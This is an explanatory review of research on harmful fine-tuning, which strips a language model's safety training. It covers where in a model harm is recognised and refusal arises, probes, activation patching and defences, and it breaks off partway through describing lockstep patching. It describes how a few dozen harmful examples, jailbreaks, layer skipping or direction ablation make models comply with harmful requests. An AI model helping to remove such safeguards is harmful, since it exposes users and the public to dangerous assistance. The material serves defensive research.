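# Harmful knowledge in the early and middle layers of language models, and why harmful learning is hard to suppress there

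## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that strips a language model of its safety behaviour. Before releasing a chatbot, developers teach it to decline requests for help with a burglary or a poison. A few dozen examples in which someone asks for such help and gets it can undo that training. Much of the research on this problem is about where in the model this happens. A language model is a stack of layers, and several studies have traced safe behaviour mainly to the early and middle ones. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, February 2026), which presents a defence of the same name, adds that these layers also encode harmful information and are the hardest to keep from learning it. This statement combines several claims, and separating them takes some knowledge of how language models work.

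### How a transformer builds an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the model's layers in order. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31 from the input.

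Each layer adds to the vector it receives, and does so twice. An attention block adds a vector built from information about other tokens, and then a feed-forward block (also known as an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) adds another. In the notation that Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use for a single token, the two steps come down to

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the vector entering layer l, aₗ is what attention adds, and mₗ is what the feed-forward block adds after receiving xₗ + aₗ. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state at that depth. Because layers only add to the sum, whatever layer 5 contributes is still there at layer 25 unless a layer in between adds its opposite. Information can therefore stay in the hidden states through most of the network without any later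 layer using it, which is important for interpreting the experiments.

An attention block consists of many heads working in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 3 8B. For each token, a head divides a fixed total of attention among that token and the ones before it, and copies information from each in proportion to its share. This is how the last words of a request carry information about the first ones. The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Researchers often treat feed-forward blocks as a model's main store of facts, though how well that holds for dangerous facts is a separate question.

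After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token based on those scores, appends it to the text and runs again. A refusal therefore starts as a high score for an opening such as "I cannot".

### What fine-tuning changes

Training changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each head and each feed-forward block computes. The training software runs the model on an example and calculates a loss, which is large when the model gave the desired answer a low probability. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The software moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next example. The same calculation gives a gradient for a hidden state, which is how strongly a small change to the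 vector at a given layer would alter the loss. Some studies rank layers by the size of this gradient.

Fine-tuning is this procedure applied to a finished model with a small new dataset. It can update every weight, as Liu and colleagues' runs did, or it can train a small add-on. The usual add-on is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, write as

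W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and updates only the two thin matrices A and B. Their shared inner dimension r is the rank, and α is a scaling constant. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank of 16, at which a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 131,000 trained numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Either way, whoever runs the training can also freeze chosen layers by leaving their weights out of the update.

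### Two settings, and a score

Harmful fine-tuning arises in two settings that give the defender very different powers. In the first, fine-tuning as a service, a customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains its own safety-trained model on it, and the customer uses the result through the provider's servers. The customer controls only the data. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that a fraction p of the uploaded examples are harmful and the rest are ordinary.

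Customers may include harmful data by accident because they failed to clean their dataset. Huang and colleagues think this is more common than a deliberate attack. They suggest that one motive for a deliberate attacker is to frame the provider by getting harmful answers from its servers and leaving it legally liable.

The provider can filter the data, alter the loss or freeze layers. Filtering alone is not enough, because a moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested let through 7.71% of harmful examples and removed 3.64% of harmless ones. They also say that repeating the safety training after every customer's job would cost too much and might make the model worse at the task the customer paid for. Surgery belongs to this setting because it adds a penalty to the loss during the customer's run.

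In the second setting, the developer has published the weights. Anyone can download them and train them on anything, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem as central to open-model safety. Freezing layers doesn't help, because the person running the training decides what to freeze. The developer can only act before release, by changing the model so that later harmful training is slow or fails, which some researchers call immunisation. *Deep Ignorance* reports that others have consistently undone the existing techniques within several hundred training steps or fewer.

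The standard measure for both settings is the harmful score, which is the share of the fine-tuned model's answers to a set of harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. Lower is safer. Liu and colleagues use this definition. Huang and colleagues point out that other papers use GPT-4 to rate harmfulness on a five-point scale, or search the answers for fixed phrases. Some papers use the term "attack success rate". A figure of 20 in one paper may therefore not be comparable with a figure of 20 in another.

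The harmful score is also not simply 100% minus the refusal rate. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers with both a matcher for refusal phrases and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and the two disagreed on 9,653 of them. In 92% of those disagreements, the matcher found no refusal phrase but Llama Guard still rated the answer safe.

A high harmful score is fair evidence that a model will go along with harmful requests, but it is also weak evidence that the model knows anything dangerous. Liu and colleagues print a sample answer to the question of how to crack a game. It recommends learning the rules, looking for patterns and practising, yet the paper labels it as financial crime, property crime and theft.

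### The claim, taken apart

The claim appears at the end of an appendix on the importance of different layers. Liu and colleagues first review seven earlier methods for finding safety-critical layers, the layers that most change a model's safe behaviour when altered. They judge that the results largely agree on the early and middle layers. They then add their own finding that these layers "also play a key role in encoding harmful information" and "are the most difficult ...", and call for future work on targeted ways to suppress harmful learning there.

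The version in the body of the paper is narrower because it covers only "earlier layers", which it describes as harder to suppress and more important in learning from harmful samples. Both versions are based on a layer-by-layer plot of one attention statistic in two models, before and after training with the defence. Liu and colleagues do not define where the middle of a model ends, and most of the studies they cite place the end somewhere between about layer 10 and layer 20.

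Together with the earlier findings it builds on, the claim contains five propositions about the early and middle layers:

1. A model recognises harm in these layers.
2. Refusal depends on them.
3. They store harmful knowledge.
4. Harmful fine-tuning acts mainly on them.
5. Attempts to suppress harmful learning work worst in them.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "encoding harmful information", which can mean two things. A layer might carry information *about* harmfulness, such as a signal that the request is dangerous, or information that is itself harmful, such as the steps for synthesizing a dangerous substance. A defender would want to remove the second kind but keep the first, because a model needs it in order to refuse.

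### Recognition, refusal and knowledge

Suppose someone asks a 32-layer model how to pick the lock on their neighbour's front door while she is away. By layer 6, say, attention heads have combined "neighbour" and "away" with "pick the lock", and the hidden state differs consistently from the one a hobbyist's question would produce. Harm recognition here means that difference and doesn't imply awareness. Around layer 14, feed-forward blocks add the knowledge, meaning what the model learned about pins and tension wrenches from its training text. Around layer 26, other blocks raise the score of "I cannot", and the model refuses.

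If we damage only recognition, the model treats the burglar as a hobbyist and answers. If we damage only the push towards refusal, it also answers, although its hidden states still mark the request as related to burglary. If we damage only the knowledge, the model may still answer, but its instructions will not open the door. The hobbyist gets the same faulty instructions, because both people need the same facts about the lock. Much of what researchers call harmful knowledge is ordinary knowledge that someone wants for a bad purpose.

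The layer numbers in the example are invented, but Weng and colleagues found the same order, with recognition before refusal, in real models. They compared 18 pairs, each a model before and after the post-training that turns it into an assistant. Harm was easiest to read from what attention added in the early layers, and it was already readable before post-training. The push towards refusing harmful prompts came mostly from late feed-forward blocks. After post-training, the last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64% of the feed-forward blocks' positive contributions to this push, up from 23% before.

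Other experiments show that recognition of harm and refusal can occur separately in the same model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the first position, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model had wrongly accepted or refused it. At the second, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

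The team then tested whether the two signals have different effects. They extracted a direction from each place by taking the average difference between two groups of hidden states, then added it to the hidden states of harmless requests, which is called steering. They also appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No", which is both the opening of a refusal and the correct answer to the question.

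*HARC* (2026) also describes a related separation, across the model's layers rather than across the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers, roughly 20 to 28.

After harmful fine-tuning, a model can comply with nearly all harmful requests even though its hidden states still distinguish them from harmless ones. Tian and colleagues trained three models that can write code on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, then fitted linear probes to their hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier, used here to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Its performance is usually reported as an AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the late layers the AUC stayed above 0.97, yet the same models complied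 with about 97 to 98% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test set.

Refusal also depends on more than the first token. In a further test of one of these models, the probability of refusal at the first token was above 0.9 for 32 requests, but the model still produced harmful content for 22 of them.

A model can also be protected by a lack of harmful knowledge, without relying on refusal. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents on biology topics with possible weapons uses. The models were as capable as unfiltered ones in other areas, but they did badly on questions about the filtered topics and resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on such material. The protection is incomplete, because the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

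Still, knowledge and refusal affect each other. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the share of correct answers to hazardous questions in the training data from 30% to 100% and kept the refusal data constant. Models that knew more tended to be better at refusing the hazardous questions while answering harmless ones on neighbouring topics (a rank correlation of 0.54). That makes sense if a model's refusal depends partly on the answer it would otherwise have given. Removing harmful knowledge might therefore make refusal less precise.

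### Reading, intervening and training

There are three kinds of evidence on the five propositions, and much confusion in this literature comes from using one kind to support a conclusion that requires another.

Reading means measuring something inside the model without changing it. Probes are the main tool. They take little compute and can show that information is present at a given depth, but they cannot show that the model uses it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), for example, 62 of 200 harmful prompts already registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer.

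A probe may also be detecting something simpler than harm. On the prompts that Lee and colleagues used, a classifier that used only which words occurred, not hidden states, reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85. What a probe shows also depends on which model it was fitted to. Tian and colleagues fitted a new probe to each model after the attack, so their result shows that harm is still readable, but they note that it does not show that the original safety mechanism is intact. Lee and colleagues set a harder test by fitting the probe to the undamaged model and applying it unchanged to the damaged one. It still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well, but its old cut-off between the two had often stopped working because the scores had shifted as a group.

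Intervening means changing something in the model and observing its behaviour. An experimenter can ablate a component (remove its contribution), skip a layer, or use activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. Interventions can show that a layer matters to an outcome. In one *SafeDepth* case, a model that had refused to write a fake news report wrote it when layer 21 was skipped. Only six combinations of prompt and layer changed from refusal to compliance in this way according to both evaluators.

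Lee and colleagues restore refusal in a damaged model by patching in a healthy model's hidden state at layer 15. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that hidden state includes everything layers 0 to 15 have added. The result therefore shows that the healthy early part of the network is enough to restore refusal, but it doesn't single out layer 15.

Training evidence comes from running the fine-tuning and observing its effects, with or without a defence in place. Freezing layers is a borderline case because it intervenes on the training process, not on one run of the finished model. Its results can contradict what patching seems to show. In Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17, which cover the region that patching had pointed to, and trained the rest on a hundred harmful examples. The refusal rate still fell to between 0 and 1%.

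Each proposition therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Probes give direct evidence of whether a model recognises harm at a given depth, and steering can also show that the signal affects the model's behaviour. Testing whether refusal depends on a layer requires ablation or patching, because probes cannot establish this. To show that a layer stores harmful knowledge, researchers have to alter that layer and check whether the model's answers become less *accurate*, which neither a harm probe nor a harmful score measures. To find where harmful fine-tuning takes effect, they can start by comparing each layer before and after the attack. A large change is not necessarily an important one, however, so they then need to freeze layers or restore the original ones.

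The proposition about suppression needs the most evidence. Testing it requires a training run with the defence switched on, and then a measure of what each layer has still learned. That measure must mean the same thing at layer 3 as at layer 30. Liu and colleagues report that, after such a run, their attention statistic remained higher in the earlier layers than in the later ones. If the statistic tracks harmful learning in the same way at every layer, this is a sign that the early layers learned more harm.

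## Where a model can tell harmful text from harmless text

Published results conflict on whether a model recognises harmful text in its early and middle layers, although this should be the easiest of the five propositions to check, because a probe can test it at every depth. Some researchers found that probes did very poorly in the early layers, while others found that they did about as well there as at the end of the network. Much of this conflict probably comes from differences in the text each team used, since some harmful prompts can be recognised from their vocabulary alone.

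### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers start with a set of prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. They run each prompt through the model without changing any weights, and save the hidden state at one layer. Most use the hidden state of the last token, which can carry information from the whole prompt. They then fit a classifier that predicts the label from this vector, h. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use the most common kind, logistic regression:

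p = σ(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight in w, then adds up the results and a constant, b. The function σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Fitting the probe changes only w and b. Fitting a separate probe at each layer shows how well harmful prompts can be distinguished from harmless ones there.

A probe for Llama 3 8B has 4,096 weights, one for each number in the hidden state. With that many weights, it could sort a few hundred prompts perfectly even if the labels were random, so it should be judged on prompts left out of the fitting. Lee and colleagues fit each probe on four fifths of their prompts and test it on the remaining fifth, repeating the process until every fifth has been used for testing.

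A probe's measured performance also depends on the metric. AUC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, while accuracy also depends on where they fall relative to a cut-off. Suppose a probe gives two harmless prompts scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and two harmful ones 0.3 and 0.4. Its AUC is a perfect 1 because both harmful prompts rank above both harmless ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, though, it labels all four as harmless, so its accuracy is only 50%.

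Even if a probe separates harmful from harmless text perfectly, the model may not use the information the probe relies on. If a prompt contains the word "poison", the hidden state probably carries some trace of it, and a probe can use that trace whether or not it affects the model's refusals.

### Conflicting results for the early layers

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) ran 15,000 examples, half of them unsafe, through versions of an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B Chat. The examples came from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers covering 14 categories of harm. The team averaged the activations at each layer, trained a linear probe on 80% of the examples to tell unsafe from safe, and measured its accuracy on the rest. The probes did best in the middle layers and very poorly in the earlier ones.

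Goel and colleagues, by contrast, report an AUC of about 0.9 in both early and final layers. They studied five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used the last token of the prompt. The most informative layer varied from model to model, so they combined the scores from all layers into one. Weng and colleagues found that harm is easiest to read from what attention adds in the early layers, which also suggests that some signal is present early.

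Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed a harm signal from one end of the network to the other. At each layer l they calculated a harm direction:

vₗ ∝ Sₗ⁻¹(μₗ,harm − μₗ,safe)

The bracket is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. The matrix Sₗ measures how much prompts with the same label differ from one another, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of differences such as those in length or phrasing. Mohammad and Bayazıt then took the cosine between this direction and each prompt's last-token hidden state. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and increases as the two vectors align more closely. For harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed near zero until about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended at roughly 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it averaged close to zero throughout.

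A classifier may still be able to detect harmful text when the cosine is near zero. If every harmful prompt had a cosine of 0.02 at layer 4 and every harmless one had 0.01, a classifier could separate them perfectly. In the same paper, classification scores rise much less steeply across the layers than the cosines do. The paper uses F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. In Llama, the cosines from the first ten layers gave an F1 of 80.4, compared with 84.2 for the middle third of the layers and 84.9 for the last third.

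Even the 80.4 is hard to interpret, because some of the comparison conditions scored suspiciously well. Replacing the harm directions with random ones still gave an F1 of 77.2. Using the first token instead of the last gave 80.6, even though the first token's hidden state contains nothing about the rest of the prompt, because attention only copies information forwards. Either harmful and harmless prompts in this dataset open differently, or something other than harm is helping the classifier. The paper also gives two scores, 77.9 and 83.6, for what appears to be the same baseline on the same dataset, so its figures are best treated as approximate.

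The signal appeared at different depths for different types of harm. In Llama, the cosine first crossed Mohammad and Bayazıt's threshold at about layer 9 for violence, layer 14 for direct harmful requests and layer 19 for social stereotypes. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, crossed it earliest, at about layer 7. Many jailbreaks have a distinctive style, such as elaborate role-play, which a classifier can detect without any information about the intent. This is a likelier reason for the early crossing than the one Mohammad and Bayazıt give, which is that jailbreaks hide their intent and reveal it gradually. If that were the reason, jailbreaks should cross the threshold later than blunt requests.

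Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested whether the model uses the harm direction. Llama refused 94.5% of 200 jailbreak prompts. When they removed the direction from the hidden state at the layer where the cosine rose fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18, refusals fell to 61%. Removing it at layer 30 lowered them only to 88%. Harm was about as readable in the late layers as in the middle ones, so one could not have predicted this difference from classification scores. Removing the direction at layer 4 also had little effect (89%), but this is weaker evidence that the model does not need the early signal, since later layers can copy the information back in from other tokens.

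### Prompts that their words give away

Goel and colleagues took most of their harmful prompts from a public collection of red-teaming prompts, which people write to test a model's safety. Their harmless prompts came from sources like Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions, and GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. A request for malware, for example, shares almost no words with a question about how many apples are left in a basket.

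Lee and colleagues tested how well vocabulary alone separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and gives more weight to rarer words, separated Alpaca's instructions from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with an AUC of 0.992. Goel and colleagues used different harmful prompts, but a similar classifier might well match a probe's performance on them. An AUC of 0.9 at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has computed anything about harm by that point.

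One of Mohammad and Bayazıt's baselines, a classifier trained on the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them, supports this explanation. For Llama, the baseline's F1 averaged 79.0 over eight test sets, compared with 86.3 for their full method. The baseline scored 96.4 on SimpleSafetyTests, a short list of plainly harmful requests, but only 52.8 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot.

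BeaverTails is harder to classify because each label applies to a question and its answer together, so the same question can appear in both a safe pair and an unsafe one. Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car. One answer recommends calling a locksmith and showing proof of ownership, while another explains how to force the lock when nobody is around. Both answers are about cars and locks but give different advice, and a model has to combine many words to represent that difference. If Rosati and colleagues gave their model whole pairs, as the dataset's format suggests, we should expect poor results in the early layers.

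Averaging may have made their task even harder, since it mixes a few informative tokens with many neutral ones. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's tests on Llama, averaging over all tokens gave an F1 of 84.1, compared with 86.3 for the last token alone.

The conflicting results may therefore be compatible, because words associated with harm are readable from the first layers onward, while harmfulness that depends on how the words combine becomes readable in later layers. This is an inference from studies that also used different models and scores. A direct test would give both tasks to the same model and score them the same way.

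### Matched prompts and models without safety training

Lee and colleagues made vocabulary less useful for telling the two groups of prompts apart by taking both from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They chose 200 prompts that had led to answers rated as seriously unsafe, and 200 that had led only to safe answers. The bag-of-words classifier reached only 0.834 to 0.846 on these prompts, which is the score a probe has to beat.

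They also tested how much of the probes' success comes from safety training. For three models, they fitted the same probes to the base version, which has had no post-training, and gave the base and post-trained versions identical tokens. OLMo 2, in the table, is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Depth in the network | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | OLMo 2 7B, base | OLMo 2 7B, chat | OLMo 2 13B, base | OLMo 2 13B, chat |
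|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.915 | 0.958 | 0.907 | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.961 |
| 45% | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.932 | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| 60% | 0.936 | 0.971 | 0.944 | 0.976 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| 75% | 0.937 | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.976 | 0.943 | 0.969 |

Every probe did better than word counting, by at least 0.06 even in the base models. The hidden states must therefore contain information that separates harmful from harmless text and that word counts miss. Most of it is there before safety training, which raises the probes' scores by only 0.026 to 0.043. This is unsurprising, because people write about burglary differently from how they write about carpentry, and a model has to reflect that difference to predict their text well.

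Depth makes little difference within this range. All six columns are lowest at 30%, but the later layers tell harmful text from harmless text about as well as the middle ones. These results show that recognition is well established by about a third of the way through the network and lasts until at least three quarters of the way. In Llama, the 30% mark is layer 9, so the results leave out layers 0 to 8, where the other studies disagree most. The contribution of the earliest layers is still uncertain.

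### Recognition after harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning leaves in place most of the information that distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. When Rosati and colleagues trained their model on harmful answers and then fitted new probes, the probes' accuracy was no higher than before the training.

In the harder test mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues reused the probes from the undamaged models after an attack with 100 harmful examples. They tested 72 cases, covering six models at four depths with three training runs each. The AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 and exceeded the bag-of-words score in 67 cases.

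The cut-off fared much worse. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, where guessing would be right half the time, the unchanged probes were right at most 60% of the time in 49 of the 72 cases. A probe might score harmless prompts around −2 and harmful ones around 2, with the cut-off at zero. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, the order stays the same but the probe labels every prompt harmless. Something similar seems to have happened in several models. On a test with twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, some probes were right only about a third of the time, as they would be if they labelled every prompt harmless.

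A defender could reset the cut-off using harmless prompts alone. Lee and colleagues set it so that about 5% of one batch of harmless prompts would count as harmful, which improved accuracy in many cases but reduced it in some.

The main results also overstate how well the probes work, because the probes were tested on the same prompts used to fit them. In a stricter test on Llama with new prompts, the probes' AUC after the attack ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for the bag-of-words classifier. Resetting the cut-off raised the average accuracy, with both groups counted equally, from 60% to 71%. The signal survives the attack, but on new prompts some probes were hardly better than counting words.

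Goel and colleagues avoid the shifting cut-off by taking hidden states from a separate copy of the model that fine-tuning does not change. When the probe rates a training example as risky, their method gives more weight to a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning led their five models to give harmful answers to about 95 to 97% of test prompts, and this method reduced the figure to between 3 and 10%. A language model that read and rated the answers worked about as well as the probe. The defence therefore needs a usable warning about each example, but the warning does not have to come from hidden states or from a particular layer.

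### Recognising harm without harmful knowledge

Because probe accuracy did not improve, Rosati and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning doesn't teach a model new information about harmfulness but uses what the model already contains. This is a reasonable conclusion about recognition, but it doesn't mean the model has learned nothing harmful. A model trained on burglary manuals might learn a great deal about locks, while a probe that could already tell burglars' requests from hobbyists' would score the same as before.

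The bag-of-words classifier is an extreme case of detecting harmful text without containing harmful knowledge. It separates AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly, but its list of weighted words doesn't explain how to do anything, such as open a lock.

The same distinction matters for interpreting Rosati and colleagues' results for their own defence, which trains a model so that its hidden states for harmful text resemble random noise. Probes were significantly less accurate on the defended model than on the original, and a later attack did not restore their accuracy. The team take this as evidence that the defence removes information about harmful representations. But the probes measured how well the hidden states separate harmful text from harmless text, and a model needs that information to refuse harmful requests. Testing whether the defence had also removed harmful knowledge would require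 getting the model to answer harmful questions and checking whether the answers were correct.

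## Which layers refusal depends on

Probes can show where a model recognises harm, but to find the layers that refusal depends on, researchers have to alter part of the model and check whether it still refuses. Most of these experiments on Llama models have located those layers in the first half of the network. In other model families, the layers identified tend to be later, sometimes near the end.

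### Making a group of layers stronger

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Yao and colleagues gave four chat models harmful and harmless questions in a template that always ends with the same few words. The last token's vector is therefore identical for every question when it enters layer 0, and any later difference must come from what attention has copied from earlier tokens.

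Li and colleagues compared 500 random pairs of harmless questions with 500 random pairs of one harmful and one harmless question. At each layer, they measured the angle between the last-token hidden states of the two questions in a pair. In the first few layers, the average angle was no larger for the mixed pairs than for the harmless pairs. In later layers, it grew faster for the mixed pairs, and then the gap between the two averages levelled off. They took the layers where the gap appears and grows as a first estimate of the model's "safety layers".

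They found no gap in base models and concluded that these models cannot tell harmful questions from normal ones. But the probes that Lee and colleagues fitted to base models separated the two groups with an AUC above 0.9. The gap more likely appears because a model is preparing to refuse. Refusals begin in much the same way whatever the request, so preparing one would make the hidden states for harmful questions resemble one another and differ from the rest. A base model has not learned to refuse, so it would show no gap even if a probe could easily identify harmful questions from its hidden states.

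To locate the edges of the safety layers more precisely, Li and colleagues multiplied all the weights in several consecutive layers by a number slightly above 1, which strengthens those layers' effect on the residual stream. Multiplying layers 7 to 12 of Llama 3 8B by 1.2 cut the number of harmful questions it tended to answer from 29 to 9. Including layer 6 also gave 9, so they could not tell from this count where the safety layers begin.

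The team therefore counted refusals of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. They had 721 of these. They moved the upper edge of the group and then the lower edge, looking for the most refusals. (For Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model that already refused 270 of the questions, they weakened the layers and looked for the fewest.)

Llama 2 7B Chat normally refused 169 of the questions. It refused 187 when the team multiplied layers 9 to 12 by 1.15. Extending the range up to layer 14 raised the count to 237, but including layer 15 lowered it to 218, so the team set the upper edge at 14. Extending the range down to layer 6 raised the count to 297, but adding layer 5 cut it to 189, so the final range was 6 to 14.

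Li and colleagues say such drops happen because the added layer has little to do with safety and dilutes the effect of the layers that do. But layers 6 to 14 stayed just as strong when layer 5 was strengthened too. If strengthening layer 5 removes 108 refusals, either refusal also depends on that layer, in the opposite direction, or the larger change has disrupted the model in some other way. The lower edge is where strengthening more layers stops producing more refusals, so layers below it may still matter. The search also compared only five positions for each edge, all close to the first estimate, so it could have missed an important group of layers later in the network.

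In another experiment, the team replaced the second half of the base version of Llama 3 8B with the second half of the chat version. The hybrid answered questions more logically but still could not refuse harmful ones, so the later layers cannot produce refusals on their own. However, Weng and colleagues traced most of the push towards refusal to late feed-forward blocks. The two findings are consistent if these blocks add that push only when earlier layers have supplied the right signal.

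### Disabling, perturbing and restoring parts of a model

The review by Liu and colleagues includes three other methods that alter a model's components. One of them, RSN-Tune, switches off "safety neurons", individual units inside a layer, and measures how much more often attacks succeed. In Llama 2 7B Chat, disabling these neurons in the first 10 layers nearly broke the model's safety mechanisms. Another, SWAT, perturbs separate parts of each layer, such as the matrices that determine which tokens an attention head draws on. Safety declined most when the perturbed parts were in early to middle layers, such as layers 0 to 12.

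NLSR repairs a model that fine-tuning has damaged. It scores how important each neuron is, finds those that have diverged from a safe reference model, and replaces their weights with the reference model's. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, repairing layers 8 to 11 reduced the harmful score most, but an undamaged model may produce its refusals in other layers.

The effect of disabling neurons in an early layer is hard to interpret because it changes the input to every later layer. A model might stop refusing because the disabled neurons detect harm, or because the next 20 layers receive input unlike anything in training. Disabling the same number of unrelated neurons in the same layers would help distinguish these two explanations.

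This may partly explain why RSN-Tune disagrees with Li and colleagues about Llama 2 7B Chat. RSN-Tune points to layers 0 to 9 and Li and colleagues to layers 6 to 14, which overlap in only four layers. Li and colleagues also conclude that the very first layers play no part in identifying harmful input.

### Perturbing the weights after fine-tuning

The clearest exceptions to the early-and-middle pattern come from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, which presents a method for repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning. The team first found that adding random noise to all the weights lowered the harmful score. Unfortunately it also damaged the model's performance on the customer's task, and with the strongest noise accuracy fell to 0.7%. They therefore replaced the noise with a calculated perturbation:

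ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

Here w is the model's weights and h(w) is its loss on a set of harmful examples. Adding ε moves the weights along the gradient of h(w), which raises this loss and makes the harmful answers less likely. Dividing the gradient by its length and multiplying by ρ fixes the total size of ε. Adding ε cut the harmful score from 44.3% to 20.1% in Llama 2 7B, from 39.6% to 10.7% in Google's Gemma 2 9B, and from 14.1% to 5.2% in Alibaba's Qwen2 7B.

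Wang and colleagues then added up the absolute size of the perturbation in each layer, and they interpret a larger perturbation as a sign that the layer is more important for safety. The perturbation was largest in the earlier layers in Llama and in the middle and final layers in Gemma. In Qwen, it grew with depth and peaked in the final layers.

The comparison divides one perturbation of the whole model by layer, although Liu and colleagues describe the method as injecting perturbations into different layers. It therefore does not show what would happen if one layer were perturbed alone. Since ε is a rescaled gradient, it shows where small weight changes would most affect the loss on harmful answers. This loss is related to refusal but is not the same thing, because a model can also become less likely to give a harmful answer by losing the ability to write a coherent one.

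The models were also different from those in the other studies. Wang and colleagues safety-trained base models themselves, using 5,000 examples, while Li and colleagues used chat models as their developers had released them. This difference in models may explain some of the disagreement about layers.

### How far the studies agree

The last column of the results table gives layer positions as percentages of the network's depth. For example, layers 6 to 12 of 32 begin after 19% of the network and end at 41%. Liu and colleagues do not name the models used for the SWAT and NLSR results.

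| Method | Model | Most important layers | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening layers (Li and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 6–12 of 32 | 19–41% |
| Strengthening layers | Llama 2 7B Chat | 6–14 of 32 | 19–47% |
| Strengthening layers | Gemma 2B | 6–11 of 18 | 33–67% |
| Weakening layers | Phi-3 mini | 11–15 of 32 | 34–50% |
| Disabling neurons (RSN-Tune) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0–9 of 32 | 0–31% |
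| Perturbing modules (SWAT) | – | 0–12 | – |
| Restoring neurons (NLSR) | – | 8–11 | – |
| Perturbing all weights (Wang and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | earlier layers | – |
| Perturbing all weights | Gemma 2 9B | middle and final layers | – |
| Perturbing all weights | Qwen2 7B | final layers | – |

Liu and colleagues describe the results from these five methods, from Rosati and colleagues' probes and from a gradient-based method as "largely consistent" on the early and middle layers. In their own list, however, two of the three models that Wang and colleagues studied do not fit this description.

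The description is also loose enough to fit many possible results. The broadest range in the review covers roughly the first 20 layers. Seven consecutive layers chosen at random from a 32-layer model would fall entirely within that range more than half the time, so agreement at this level is not very informative.

Several results cluster more closely, around layers 6 to 12, but they are weaker evidence than they would be if they came from a wide range of models. Among the named models in the table, only the Llamas have important layers that begin in the first third of the network. Rosati and colleagues' probes, which did best around layer 10, were also fitted to a Llama model, and they measured recognition of harm, not refusal. The same layer number can also be at different relative depths in different models. Layer 11 is a little over a third of the way through Llama 3 8B but two thirds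 of the way through Gemma 2B.

The evidence for Llama models is therefore largely consistent, with some disagreement over the very first layers. For the other models, the evidence is better for middle layers than for early ones. The late layers that Wang and colleagues found in Gemma and Qwen are a reason to doubt that refusal depends on early and middle layers in those models, but they don't refute it, because the size of a perturbation is only indirect evidence about refusal.

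### Copying hidden states from a healthy model

It is easier to compare model families when one team applies the same test to all of them. Lee and colleagues did this with six models from four families, using a form of activation patching that they call lockstep patching. It requires a healthy model and a copy that harmful fine-tuning has damaged. At layer 15, for example, it works as follows:

1. The experimenters give both models the same harmful prompt.
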